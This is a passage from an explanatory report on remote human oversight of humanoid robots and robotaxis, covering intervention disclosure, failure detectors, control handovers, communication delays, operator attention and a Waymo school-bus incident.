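| Outside observers with access to the control room and network | A hidden operator, a doctored log | How the robot does on another day or at another site |
| Tasks and rooms that outsiders choose and the maker has not seen | Recorded routines, rehearsed sets | A skilled remote operator |

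Observers need to see more than the robot, as Munster's experience shows. Disconnecting the robot from every network would be a more direct test. If it keeps working, nobody is steering it remotely. But a robot that stops was not necessarily controlled by a person, because some robots send their camera images to a policy on a distant server and can't run without it.

An intervention log is only useful if the company defines an intervention in advance. The log should record every hint, takeover, stop and reset, with the time and the reason. It should also record every attempt that needed no help, because ten interventions could mean that the robot fails constantly or hardly ever, depending on the total number of attempts.

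Figure published something close to a test on unseen tasks in September 2026. It ran one of its models in 30 homes the robot had never entered, using the same version of the model for each task in every home. Figure counted any attempt that needed a human intervention for safety as a failure. Training the model on human video first had raised its success rate from 9 to 56 percent, according to Token Runner.

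These are still the company's own measurements, but they are much more informative than a highlight reel because they include a success rate, even though it isn't flattering. The rule also implies that somebody was ready to step in. For safety, the most useful number would be how many failures ended with that person intervening, which a single success rate doesn't show.

### Driverless-vehicle companies and the US Senate

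Driverless-vehicle companies have much larger operations than humanoid makers and keep detailed records, but they don't publish how often people help their vehicles either. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote workers were called on, for example per mile or per trip, and how often their input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven declined to give a frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

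The office published the companies' replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Only May Mobility argued that the rates "aren't comparable and could be misleading", because companies have no standard way to measure them and its own technology changes quickly. It also called the rates confidential. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how its system performs and that the data were trade secrets. Tesla did not answer the question and cited trade secrets for what it had left out. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora answered only that the frequency "varies", and Zoox described its remote guidance without giving a figure.

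Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. The drop suggests progress on obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

The argument about comparability has some merit. Waymo says its vehicles often send a request for help while still working on the problem, and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If a fleet sends 100 requests and resolves 80 without an agent, one company might report 100 interventions and another 20 for the same driving.

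Companies have reason to publish definitions along with their numbers, and they could report requests, answers and changed plans separately. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. For now, outsiders can only set rough limits on how much help the cars receive. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time and provides some 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents spend at most 1.8 minutes per trip on average, including waiting time. That could mean one long intervention every few trips or several short ones on each.

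Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, since a rival could learn a lot from detailed figures, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who would keep them confidential. Markey's office found Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's remote workers, unlike those at the other companies, may drive a car on the road, at up to 10 miles per hour.

### What a buyer cannot judge

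A buyer who thinks a robot acts alone won't ask what happens when no one is supervising it. Suppose a warehouse manager watches a robot complete 1,000 tasks without hurting anyone, and doesn't know that a remote supervisor stopped it 20 times. That record measures the safety of the robot and the supervisor together. If one in ten of those stops prevented a collision with a person, the robot alone would have hit someone twice in 1,000 tasks, or twice in a five-day week at 200 tasks a day.

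Telling the buyer that the demonstration involved a minder solves only part of the problem, because the demonstration's safety record doesn't carry over if the maker later replaces the minder with a remote supervisor. A minder standing three metres away sees the whole scene, hears a shout and can press the stop button in about a second. A remote supervisor has to work from the robot's cameras over a network, and may be looking after other robots too.

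If an operator steered the robot around a toddler in the video, viewers also can't tell how it would behave near one if the wifi dropped. It might freeze, carry on with its last command or hand control to a policy that has never done the task alone. A buyer who knew about the operator would want to test this before letting the robot near a child, and would also ask how many operators are on duty at night.

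Aurora's reply to the senator contains the kind of statement such a buyer needs. The company wrote that it requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote specialist answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway on their own. A humanoid maker would have to commit to the same for a robot that is halfway down a staircase with a laundry basket and has no similar safe place to stop.

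## How control passes from robot to person and back

Aurora's rule covers a truck that asks for help and gets no answer. A handover can also go wrong before the robot asks and after a person has replied. It has five steps, and a humanoid carrying a mug of tea could fail at any of them:

1. Something triggers a request. The trigger may come too late or not at all.
2. The robot waits. A mug that is already tilting may spill in the meantime.
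3. The system connects a person. Everyone may be busy, or the operator may get the wrong robot's camera view.
4. The person advises the robot or drives it. The person may misjudge the scene, or the link may drop halfway through.
5. Control returns to the policy, which may be unable to carry on from wherever the person left the arm.

### What triggers a request

The simplest trigger for a handover is a schedule, as with 1X's booked sessions, but a schedule can't respond to anything the robot does. A person watching the robot can take over when they see a problem, even one the robot's software hasn't detected, but only while they are paying attention.

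Software can also trigger the request by estimating how uncertain the policy's output is or how unfamiliar the scene is. Engineers can train several copies of a policy on different samples of the data and measure how much their proposed movements differ. With a single policy that plans movements in short, overlapping batches, they can measure how much successive batches disagree where they overlap. One of the detectors tested in *FailureSpot* (2026) does this. If one batch moves the gripper to the left of the mug and the next moves it to the right, the policy probably hasn't located the handle.

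A failure detector checks for signs that the task is going wrong. Engineers usually train it on recordings of successful and failed attempts. Its input is often the activity inside the policy's neural network instead of the camera images. It produces a score at each step, and the robot raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### Fitting requests to the people available

If the threshold for requesting help is too low, the robot keeps interrupting people unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the robot carries on when it should have asked. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may cut costs, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

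*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method from the University of California, Berkeley, fits the robot's requests for help to the amount of help that people can give. The supervisor picks a target, such as one request in every hundred decisions, and the software sets the threshold for requesting help so that only about the top 1 percent of past scores would have crossed it. One score measures novelty by how much copies of the policy disagree. Another measures risk, using a learned estimate of how likely the task is to fail from the current position. The risk score is needed because a delicate step, such as setting a full mug on a crowded shelf, can be familiar to the policy and still often fail.

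This kind of budget sets how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how dangerous its surroundings are. If a robot moves from a tidy flat to a house with toddlers, its scores rise and it asks more often. If the company then recalculates the threshold to return to one request in a hundred, the robot will carry on in situations where it would previously have asked.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that starts from an acceptable error rate. When someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists possible next actions and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot acts, and if several are left, it asks the person to choose. The threshold is set with a statistical method called conformal prediction,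 so that the correct option is among those kept at least, say, 85 percent of the time. KnowNo settles what to do before the robot moves, so it can't detect a mug slipping later.

Recent failure detectors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms while the robot is moving. For example, engineers might record 99 successful runs and note the highest score, or peak, in each. To allow false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, they set the threshold at the 95th lowest peak. A new successful run's peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands above the threshold at most 5 times in 100. For n runs and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th lowest peak. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold during the task because scores rise and fall even in successful runs.

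The guarantee on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, and runs in a new kitchen may not. The engineers set the threshold using only successful runs, so the guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, and even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it.

Combining detectors catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. If each detector gave false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, independently of the other, the pair would give them in almost 10 percent.

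### How well failure detectors work

Detectors do fairly well on tasks like those in their training data and much worse on new ones. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs and not the aftermath. They measured the share of failures it flagged at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. An alarm unrelated to failure would score at most 20 percent on this measure.

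| Test | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar elements in a new combination | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| Simulation, a wholly new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The real-robot test on a new task most closely resembles use in a home, and there the method did only slightly better than chance, though it beat the others compared. The scoring is also lenient about timing, because an alarm at the moment of failure counts as early. Such an alarm could stop the robot from making things worse, but it gives a remote person no time to prevent the failure.

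Thresholds also become less reliable on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a standard conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71 percent of simulated runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21 percent on new ones. Their own method sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures. On new tasks, it stayed within the false-alarm limit in 40 to 86 percent of the runs where it gave a threshold. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs it gave none because the data couldn't support the requested limits, which is useful for a company to know before it puts the robot in a customer's home.

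Operators also need to know how many alarms are real. If a share π of attempts fail, and the detector flags a share d of failures and a share f of successes, the chance that an alarm is real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). With d at 80 percent and f at 5 percent, 87 percent of alarms are real when the robot fails 30 percent of the time. If the robot improves until it fails 4 percent of the time, only 40 percent of the same detector's alarms are real. Operators may therefore start to dismiss alarms when the robot becomes good enough to sell, because most of the alarms they see are false.

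In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on an alarm helps. They ran two policies on simulated tabletop tasks and saved the full simulation state every few movements. They then went back to each saved moment and tried different responses, more than 128,000 times in all. One policy failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures included a saved moment from which the policy had at least even odds of succeeding if left alone. Allowing a scripted recovery as well, in which the arm pauses, puts down what it is holding and backs away, raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response offered such odds at any saved moment.

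The alarms also tended to come late. For the 14 failures that the policy could have recovered from alone, the last chance to recover came at a median of step 44 out of 220. A detector for lack of progress caught 88 percent of this policy's failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average, about four and a half seconds later at 20 steps a second. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of failures. Part of the problem is that these attempts go wrong so early, and an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73 percent of the recoverable cases.

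False alarms can also outweigh the benefit of stopping failures early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assigned a penalty of one unit to resetting the scene and a tenth of a unit to the time a typical successful attempt takes. A detector that stopped every failure at the start would save about 0.23 units per failure, while each needless reset would add about 1.3 units, including the replacement attempt. Since 13.7 percent of attempts failed, such a detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of (0.137/0.863) × (0.23/1.3), or about 2.8 percent. The actual detector had a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent but reached 7.25 percent. Another type, which uses the policy's internal activity, had the same target but reached 26.5 percent.

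This calculation covers only time and resets. If a failure could scald someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting. The tests also used no real hardware, and every failed attempt in them ran out of time. A score that only counted elapsed time therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, which is a good reason to distrust a detector's reported accuracy.

### When the robot never asks

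Failures like the tilting mug may be the most dangerous kind, because the robot might never request help. If the policy has learned that a closed gripper means a secure grip, copies trained on similar data will make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs won't reveal it. A detector that monitors the policy's internal activity will also find the pattern of a normal grasp.

In the tests, the detectors often raised no alarm. The lack-of-progress detector missed 12 percent of one policy's failures and 48 percent of the other's. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of detector and response raised no alarms on the test data. A company that tunes its robots to save operators' time could unintentionally end up with robots that raise no alarms.

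Remote assistance that depends on requests offers no protection when the robot fails to recognize a problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's agents do not continuously monitor vehicles but respond to requests from the driving system. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the cars also send requests in ambiguous situations that they could confidently handle alone. This brings agents in more often, but the software still has to detect that the situation is ambiguous.

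A robot therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on the policy's assessment of the situation. A force sensor in the wrist could detect the mug's weight shifting, and a fixed rule could stop the arm whenever an open container tilts too far. A person watching could see that the tea is about to spill. Each covers only some failures, and a person can watch only so many robots.

### The HELP system, step by step

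*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that handles the whole sequence of passing control from robot to person and back. Two people look after twelve robot arms that do laboratory chores, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator. The system is designed to collect training data efficiently rather than to provide safety, but a humanoid company would need most of the same parts.

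Each robot is always in one of four states. In the execution state, it carries out movements sent by a policy running on a central server. With each batch of movements, the server also sends two yes-or-no signals, one for whether a person should take over and one for whether the task is finished.

The takeover state begins when the server's prediction triggers it or a person requests it. The robot's computer immediately discards any movements it has received but not yet carried out. Policies plan movements in batches, so without this step the arm would keep following an outdated plan after the operator believed it had stopped. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated tests, a batch lasted 0.4 seconds, in which time an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 10 centimetres.

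The robot then stands by and enters the human-control state only once commands are arriving from the operator's virtual-reality equipment, so it never follows a person who isn't yet connected. Standing by is harder for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a bench, because the humanoid has to keep its balance while it waits.

In the reset state, the robot abandons the task and locks itself so that someone can reach in and rearrange the objects. As described, this lock is part of the robot's ordinary control software, but a factory would normally want a safety-rated function before anyone put their hands near the arm.

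A floor operator walks among the robots, watches them work, resets the scenes and can force a takeover by pressing a key on a portable Bluetooth keyboard. A teleoperator sits wearing a headset and only drives whichever robot needs it, a skill that can take weeks or months to learn. The system sends that robot's camera view to the headset and the teleoperator's commands to the robot. A routing error would be serious because the teleoperator would be moving an arm they couldn't see.

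The floor operator also trains the takeover predictor. Each time the operator calls for a takeover, the system stores the camera view as an example of when to request one, and it uses ordinary running as examples of when not to. The predictor can therefore learn the operator's judgement, but it will probably miss the same problems the operator misses. If the operator overlooks a particular kind of bad grip, the predictor may learn to treat it as normal.

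After one or two rounds of training on the collected data, the policies succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of attempts. On the refrigerator task, successes per hour rose from 10 to 42. Remote help can evidently reduce how often robots need it. But HELP's floor operator is in the room, notices failures that the software misses, and can walk over to the robot. A company using the same arrangement in private homes would have a teleoperator but no floor operator.

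### Advice or direct control

Waymo and Tesla have made different choices about what a remote person may do once connected. Their replies to Senator Markey, in the same file as Interiano's, set out the limits:

| Company | Usual help | Most direct intervention | Speed limit on that intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers questions and suggests paths, which the car can reject | Prompts a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at fixed steering angles | 2 mph |
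| Tesla | Gives advice, changes the route or path, nudges the car a short way | Drives the car directly as a last resort | 10 mph |

Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Motional's cars similarly stop, send a human agent a proposed plan to approve or change, and check their surroundings again before moving. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the 2 mph prompt outside training.

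Tesla's operators can take direct control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though another part of Tesla's letter requires it to be stationary. Before handing over control, the system checks the connection and the car's health. Tesla argues that direct control lets an operator promptly move a car out of a bad position, where it would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a field worker. The time saved matters if the car is blocking an ambulance.

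The drawback is that the operator's mistakes can more easily affect how the car moves. In July 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* reported that Tesla had filed a crash report with the US road-safety regulator that was formally classified as a remote operator collision (Walford, 2026). According to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), the car, a Model Y, hit a tree stump without major damage, and the report was Tesla's first to name a human teleoperator as the cause. The speed cap helps keep such crashes minor, though a car still has 25 times as much kinetic energy at 10 mph as at 2 mph.

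Remote advice seems safer than direct control when the robot is competent enough to use it. A robotaxi that asks for help can usually still steer, brake and avoid pedestrians, and only needs help understanding an unusual situation. Humanoids often lack the skill to do the task at all. If a robot can't fold a shirt, advice won't help, and someone has to control its arms remotely. Humanoid makers will therefore probably depend on direct control for longer than robotaxi companies have, and without the equivalent of a driving system that can reliably overrule a bad command.

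### If the link drops while a person is driving

Using a remote driver where a car's automated system can't cope, such as at a construction site, can be dangerous, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. If the connection fails halfway through the site, the remote driver can't control the car, and the automated system wasn't designed to drive there. Nobody has specified what the car does next, so it might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

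Operators usually decide where to allow remote driving based on network quality. Brettin and colleagues argue that this can't support a safety case, because a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. They propose allowing teleoperation only where the vehicle can bring itself to an acceptable stop without the remote driver. A separate system built only for stopping could do this. It would have to take account of the surroundings, since several of the same authors judged from earlier simulations that braking in a straight line on a city street could be unsafe with another car following.

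Stopping safely usually takes less skill than finishing the job, so this rule can allow teleoperation even in places the machine can't handle alone. A car that can't find its way through a construction site may still be able to see the workers and stop clear of them, and a humanoid that can't load a dishwasher may be able to put down a plate. The rule may still forbid teleoperation in some of the places where it would be most useful.

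For humanoids, the rule would mean checking each task in advance. A remote operator could fold laundry at a table, because the robot can let go of the shirt and stand still if the wifi fails. The operator could walk the robot downstairs with a basket only if the robot could steady itself or get down without help at every step. Few makers could promise that today, so stairs would probably be off limits to remote operators as well as to the policy.

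Holding still is sometimes the right response when communication fails. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) built a bolt-tightening arm that keeps following the last position it received, while yielding to contact forces so that it doesn't damage the pipe. That suits an arm with a fixed base, but a humanoid that held its last commanded position mid-step would fall over.

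### Handing control back

Returning control is risky because the policy has to start from a situation the operator created. The operator may have gripped a mug from above, in a way that never appears in the policy's training data, or moved it to an unexpected counter. The policy may then repeat the mistake that led to the takeover. The arm may also jerk if the policy sends it a target position calculated from an old image.

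*ThriftyDAgger* keeps control from bouncing back and forth between robot and person by making it harder to return control than to request help. The person keeps control until the policy's proposed movements are close to the person's own and the estimated risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a request. But this test depends on the policy's own estimate of risk, so it can't be trusted when that estimate caused the trouble.

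Pagliara and colleagues instead rely on the operator, who approves each step of the job before the system goes on. Before a person can take over by hand, the handheld controller has to point the same way as the tool on the robot, so that the arm doesn't jump when the two connect. A similar check would make sense when the operator hands control back. The system could show where the policy is about to move the arm, and the operator could approve the movement before letting go.

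An intervention can also leave the robot worse off. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately weakened one policy by adding errors to its movements, and it failed 51 times in one test. In 50 of those failures, there was a moment from which the policy would have had at least an even chance of succeeding if left alone. When the scripted recovery ran before the policy resumed, only 43 of the failures had such a moment. The drop could be because the script took up 20 to 30 of the 220 steps, or because it left the arm in a place the policy hadn't chosen.

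The operator also has to hand back control cleanly, which may not have happened with the Optimus robot in Miami. An enabling switch like the one on a teach pendant would stop the operator's commands as soon as the operator let go, and the robot should then settle into a stable posture before the policy takes over again. With both safeguards, a robot whose operator was called away in the middle of a task would stand still, although it might still be holding an object.

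## How quickly and how reliably a remote person can respond

A handover can go right at every step and still come too late. Up to eight delays separate the start of a hazard from the moment the robot is safe:

1. **Detection.** A sensor, the robot's software or a person notices that something is wrong.
2. **Notification.** The alarm reaches the control centre and appears on a screen.
3. **Waiting for a free person.** This depends mainly on how many robots share each supervisor.
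4. **Video delay.** The supervisor sees the scene as it was a moment ago.
5. **Understanding the scene.** The supervisor works out what is happening.
6. **Deciding.** The supervisor chooses a response.
7. **Command delay.** The command travels back to the robot, and a wireless stop adds a delay of its own.
8. **Stopping.** The robot comes to rest or finishes correcting the problem.

Together, these delays must be shorter than the time to harm. A supervisor already watching the right robot avoids several of them. A faster network shortens only the notification, video and command delays, and the equipment at each end causes part of those delays. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains that a vehicle's sensors have to capture the scene and a screen has to display it, and that the operator's command then passes through the vehicle's computers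 before its actuators move.

### A moving arm and a pan on the hob

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a person half a metre away. A supervisor is already watching, the network takes 0.15 seconds each way, the supervisor needs 1 second to react, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The arm would reach the person after half a second, but the whole response takes 1.6 seconds. In that time, the arm would travel 1.45 metres, made up of 1.3 metres at full speed and 0.15 metres while slowing down evenly.

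By then, the supervisor has had the relevant picture on the screen for only 0.35 seconds. Even with no network delay, the arm would need 1.15 metres to stop. With the delay, the supervisor would have to react within 0.05 seconds to prevent the collision, which nobody can do.

Slowing the arm down helps much more. At 250 millimetres per second, the limit for close-range programming, it would travel about 36 centimetres during the same response and stop short of the person. A sensor on the robot that triggered the stop within 0.05 seconds could protect the person even with the arm at full speed, because the arm would come to rest after 20 centimetres.

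Suppose a humanoid has left a pan of soup on a hot hob and gone to fold laundry. Nobody is watching, so the response includes all eight delays. The reaction, stopping and other handling times in both examples are illustrative.

| Delay | Moving arm, supervisor watching | Pan on the hob, nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Included in reaction time | 10 s |
| Notification | None | 1 s |
| Waiting for a free person | None | 10 s |
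| Video delay | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Understanding and deciding | 1 s | 33 s |
| Command delay | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Stopping the arm or turning off the hob | 0.3 s | 10 s |
| **Total** | **1.6 s** | **About 64 s** |

Soup takes much longer than a minute to boil dry, so the supervisor has time to spare. If the robot can't turn the knob, the supervisor can phone the household. The supervisor usually has enough time when a robot has stopped in a doorway, too, and can spend a minute looking around before walking it aside. In the pan example, the video and command delays make up about half a percent of the total time.

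### The delays companies report

Five of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Markey questioned gave some figure for how long a message takes to travel between a vehicle and a remote worker. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way delays:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
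| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo told Senator Markey that delay depends much less on physical distance than on the route data take through the network. Its US centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office objected that the delay for agents abroad is two-thirds longer. That adds 0.2 seconds to a round trip, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time. The difference matters to someone steering the robot but hardly matters to someone answering a question.

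Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Worst-case delays are more useful for judging safety, and May Mobility's is roughly four times its usual delay.

Markey had also asked how long it takes for a person to start handling a vehicle's request. Only Waymo came close to answering. In its letter, published in the same file as Interiano's, Waymo says the average time from request to advice, including the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, network delay would be about 6 percent of the total at a US centre. Waymo assesses its agents partly on handling time, and Motional assesses its own on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, so both companies could publish much more informative numbers than network delay.

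### Steering a robot with a delay

Delay matters most when a person controls the robot's movements directly. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route while software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the volunteers drove more slowly and strayed farther from the route. When the researchers compared neighbouring delays, the first statistically significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings showed signs of greater mental effort between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

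Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because speed and brain activity didn't change significantly between 400 and 500. This limit seems too high, because the volunteers' steering had already worsened well before 400 milliseconds. Ten volunteers are also too few to rule out smaller effects at shorter delays.

An operator driving a real robot experiences the video delay plus the command delay. Waymo's medians add up to 300 milliseconds for agents in the US and 500 for agents abroad, and Motional's figures add up to 380. All three totals are in or above the range where the volunteers' steering got worse. This supports Waymo's argument for giving its cars advice instead of driving them remotely. Such delays are a problem for humanoid makers, whose robots still often need someone to control their arms.

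The machine itself can add even more delay. In about 250 seconds of remote driving recorded for *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged the system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car travels about four metres in 750 milliseconds.

Over very long distances, delay can make fine control impractical. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), operators controlled robots about 10,000 kilometres away with a delay that averaged about one second and was sometimes longer. With that delay, an operator could probably still tell a robot to put down a plate, but could not react in time to catch one that was sliding.

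### How long it takes to understand a scene

A supervisor who has just connected must spot the relevant objects, work out how they relate and predict what will happen next. Researchers call this situation awareness, and gaining it takes much longer than sending a message.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 licensed drivers 24 animated clips of motorway traffic, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds and containing four or six other cars. After each clip, the drivers placed the cars on a map of the road and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placements improved with viewing time until about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. A remote supervisor viewing a kitchen may similarly know where everyone is before working out who is about to walk into the robot.

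The experiment tested memory as well as understanding, and braking doesn't require remembering the positions of six cars. But the participants watched a screen without useful sound or any feeling of motion, so their task was more like a remote supervisor's than ordinary driving.

People can take control much sooner than they can understand the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, drivers looked up half a second after a warning and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about three seconds to check a mirror.

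*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds to take over before a possible hazard appeared with drivers who had been in control throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers taking over needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving all along.

Average times also don't show how slow the slowest responses are. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent, as Claims Journal (2017) reported. If a system allowed only the average time, many drivers would take over too late.

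These drivers were all in a vehicle or a driving simulator. A remote operator usually starts with less information. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues point out in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021) that a newly connected operator has no memory of the preceding minutes, and that video gives weaker depth cues than being in the vehicle. The vehicle's sensors may partly make up for this by showing things a driver couldn't see.

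The most relevant measurements come from autonomous off-road vehicles. *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) compared interventions in arid and wooded terrain and measured how long operators needed to understand the situation. Mutzenich and colleagues report that in field trials by Scholtz's team, operators took an average of about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it requested help without giving a cause.

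Those vehicles are about two decades old, and operators with modern cameras may well be faster. But the difference of more than two minutes is far larger than any time a company could save by reducing network delay. If understanding the scene in the pan example took 162 seconds instead of the 30 or so allowed, the response would take more than three minutes. That might still be fast enough for soup, but not for oil that has begun to smoke. A humanoid maker could probably save operators a lot of time by having the robot send a specific message, such as "I left a pan on the hob", and a short replay of what happened.

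Remote-driving procedures can allow for this delay by making the vehicle safe first. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who checks the notification, connects, assesses the scene, and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state. A parked car can wait 30 seconds for this, but a humanoid holding a tilting mug needs a response sooner.

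### Staying alert

A supervisor who watches continuously already knows the scene but has to stay alert while nothing happens. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Participants missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People who supervise automation also respond more slowly than people doing the task themselves. Schwarz, in a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, cites a study in which drivers reacted significantly later to a critical event if the car had been driving itself. Other data in the paper suggest that drivers of highly automated cars may take about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilize the car fully. The one-second reaction in the moving-arm example is therefore optimistic for someone several hours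 into a quiet shift.

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested people who only had to monitor vehicles. In 15-minute trials, 24 participants watched videos from three to nine simulated vehicles at once and had to pick out any that were stuck. They intervened 92 percent of the time when a vehicle displayed a message requesting help, and left the vehicle alone 94 percent of the time when the message didn't request it. Participants mostly followed the vehicle's assessment of whether it needed help, which is efficient when that assessment is right.

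Even in these short trials, participants failed to act on 8 percent of explicit requests. The trials were also busy, with each vehicle presenting a situation designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes. Someone watching nine vehicles would see 13 or 14 of these situations in a trial. A person supervising a reliable humanoid might see none all day and would probably pay less attention.

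Bogg and Birrell also found that an alert can make people less likely to intervene. The border around a vehicle's video normally turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. When the researchers left this alert out, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems without it. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary, so the colour may have reassured them. A reassuring status light on a humanoid's video feed could similarly lead a supervisor to ignore a tilting mug.

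Robotaxi and trucking companies handle fatigue differently. In their replies to the senator, May Mobility described a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora described 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours a shift actively working, and its software checks for inattention.

These schedules were not designed for watching one robot continuously. Waymo's agents and Tesla's operators wait for requests, which is less demanding than watching video for rare hazards. A humanoid company that wanted constant watching would probably need much shorter turns, perhaps 20 or 30 minutes, and each new supervisor would need time to understand the scene.

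### The wrong answer about a school bus

A timely response doesn't help if it is wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport-accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car passed an oncoming school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

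The car stopped, and its software sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas, but nobody was hurt.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. Seeing them drive past may have misled the agent, but the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this account in March.

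Markey's office asked whether the images were out of date and whether the agent had a US driving licence. Network delay seems unlikely to explain the agent's response, because a fraction of a second would hardly change the picture of a stationary bus. The car had already stopped, so the agent could have taken longer to look. As for the licence, Waymo accepts foreign ones only for its agents abroad, and this agent was in Michigan.

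All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its driving system is designed to reject unsafe path suggestions. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote worker had been looking at old images.

These assurances are plausible when the vehicle can check advice against something it perceives well, such as a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. A vehicle has little protection, however, against a wrong answer to a question it can't settle itself. In Austin, the software asked whether the bus's signals were active because it could not tell with certainty, and it would have needed that same fact to reject a wrong answer.

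Waymo's car may still have been monitoring the road and ready to brake for a child, but the company's record around school buses makes that less reassuring. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

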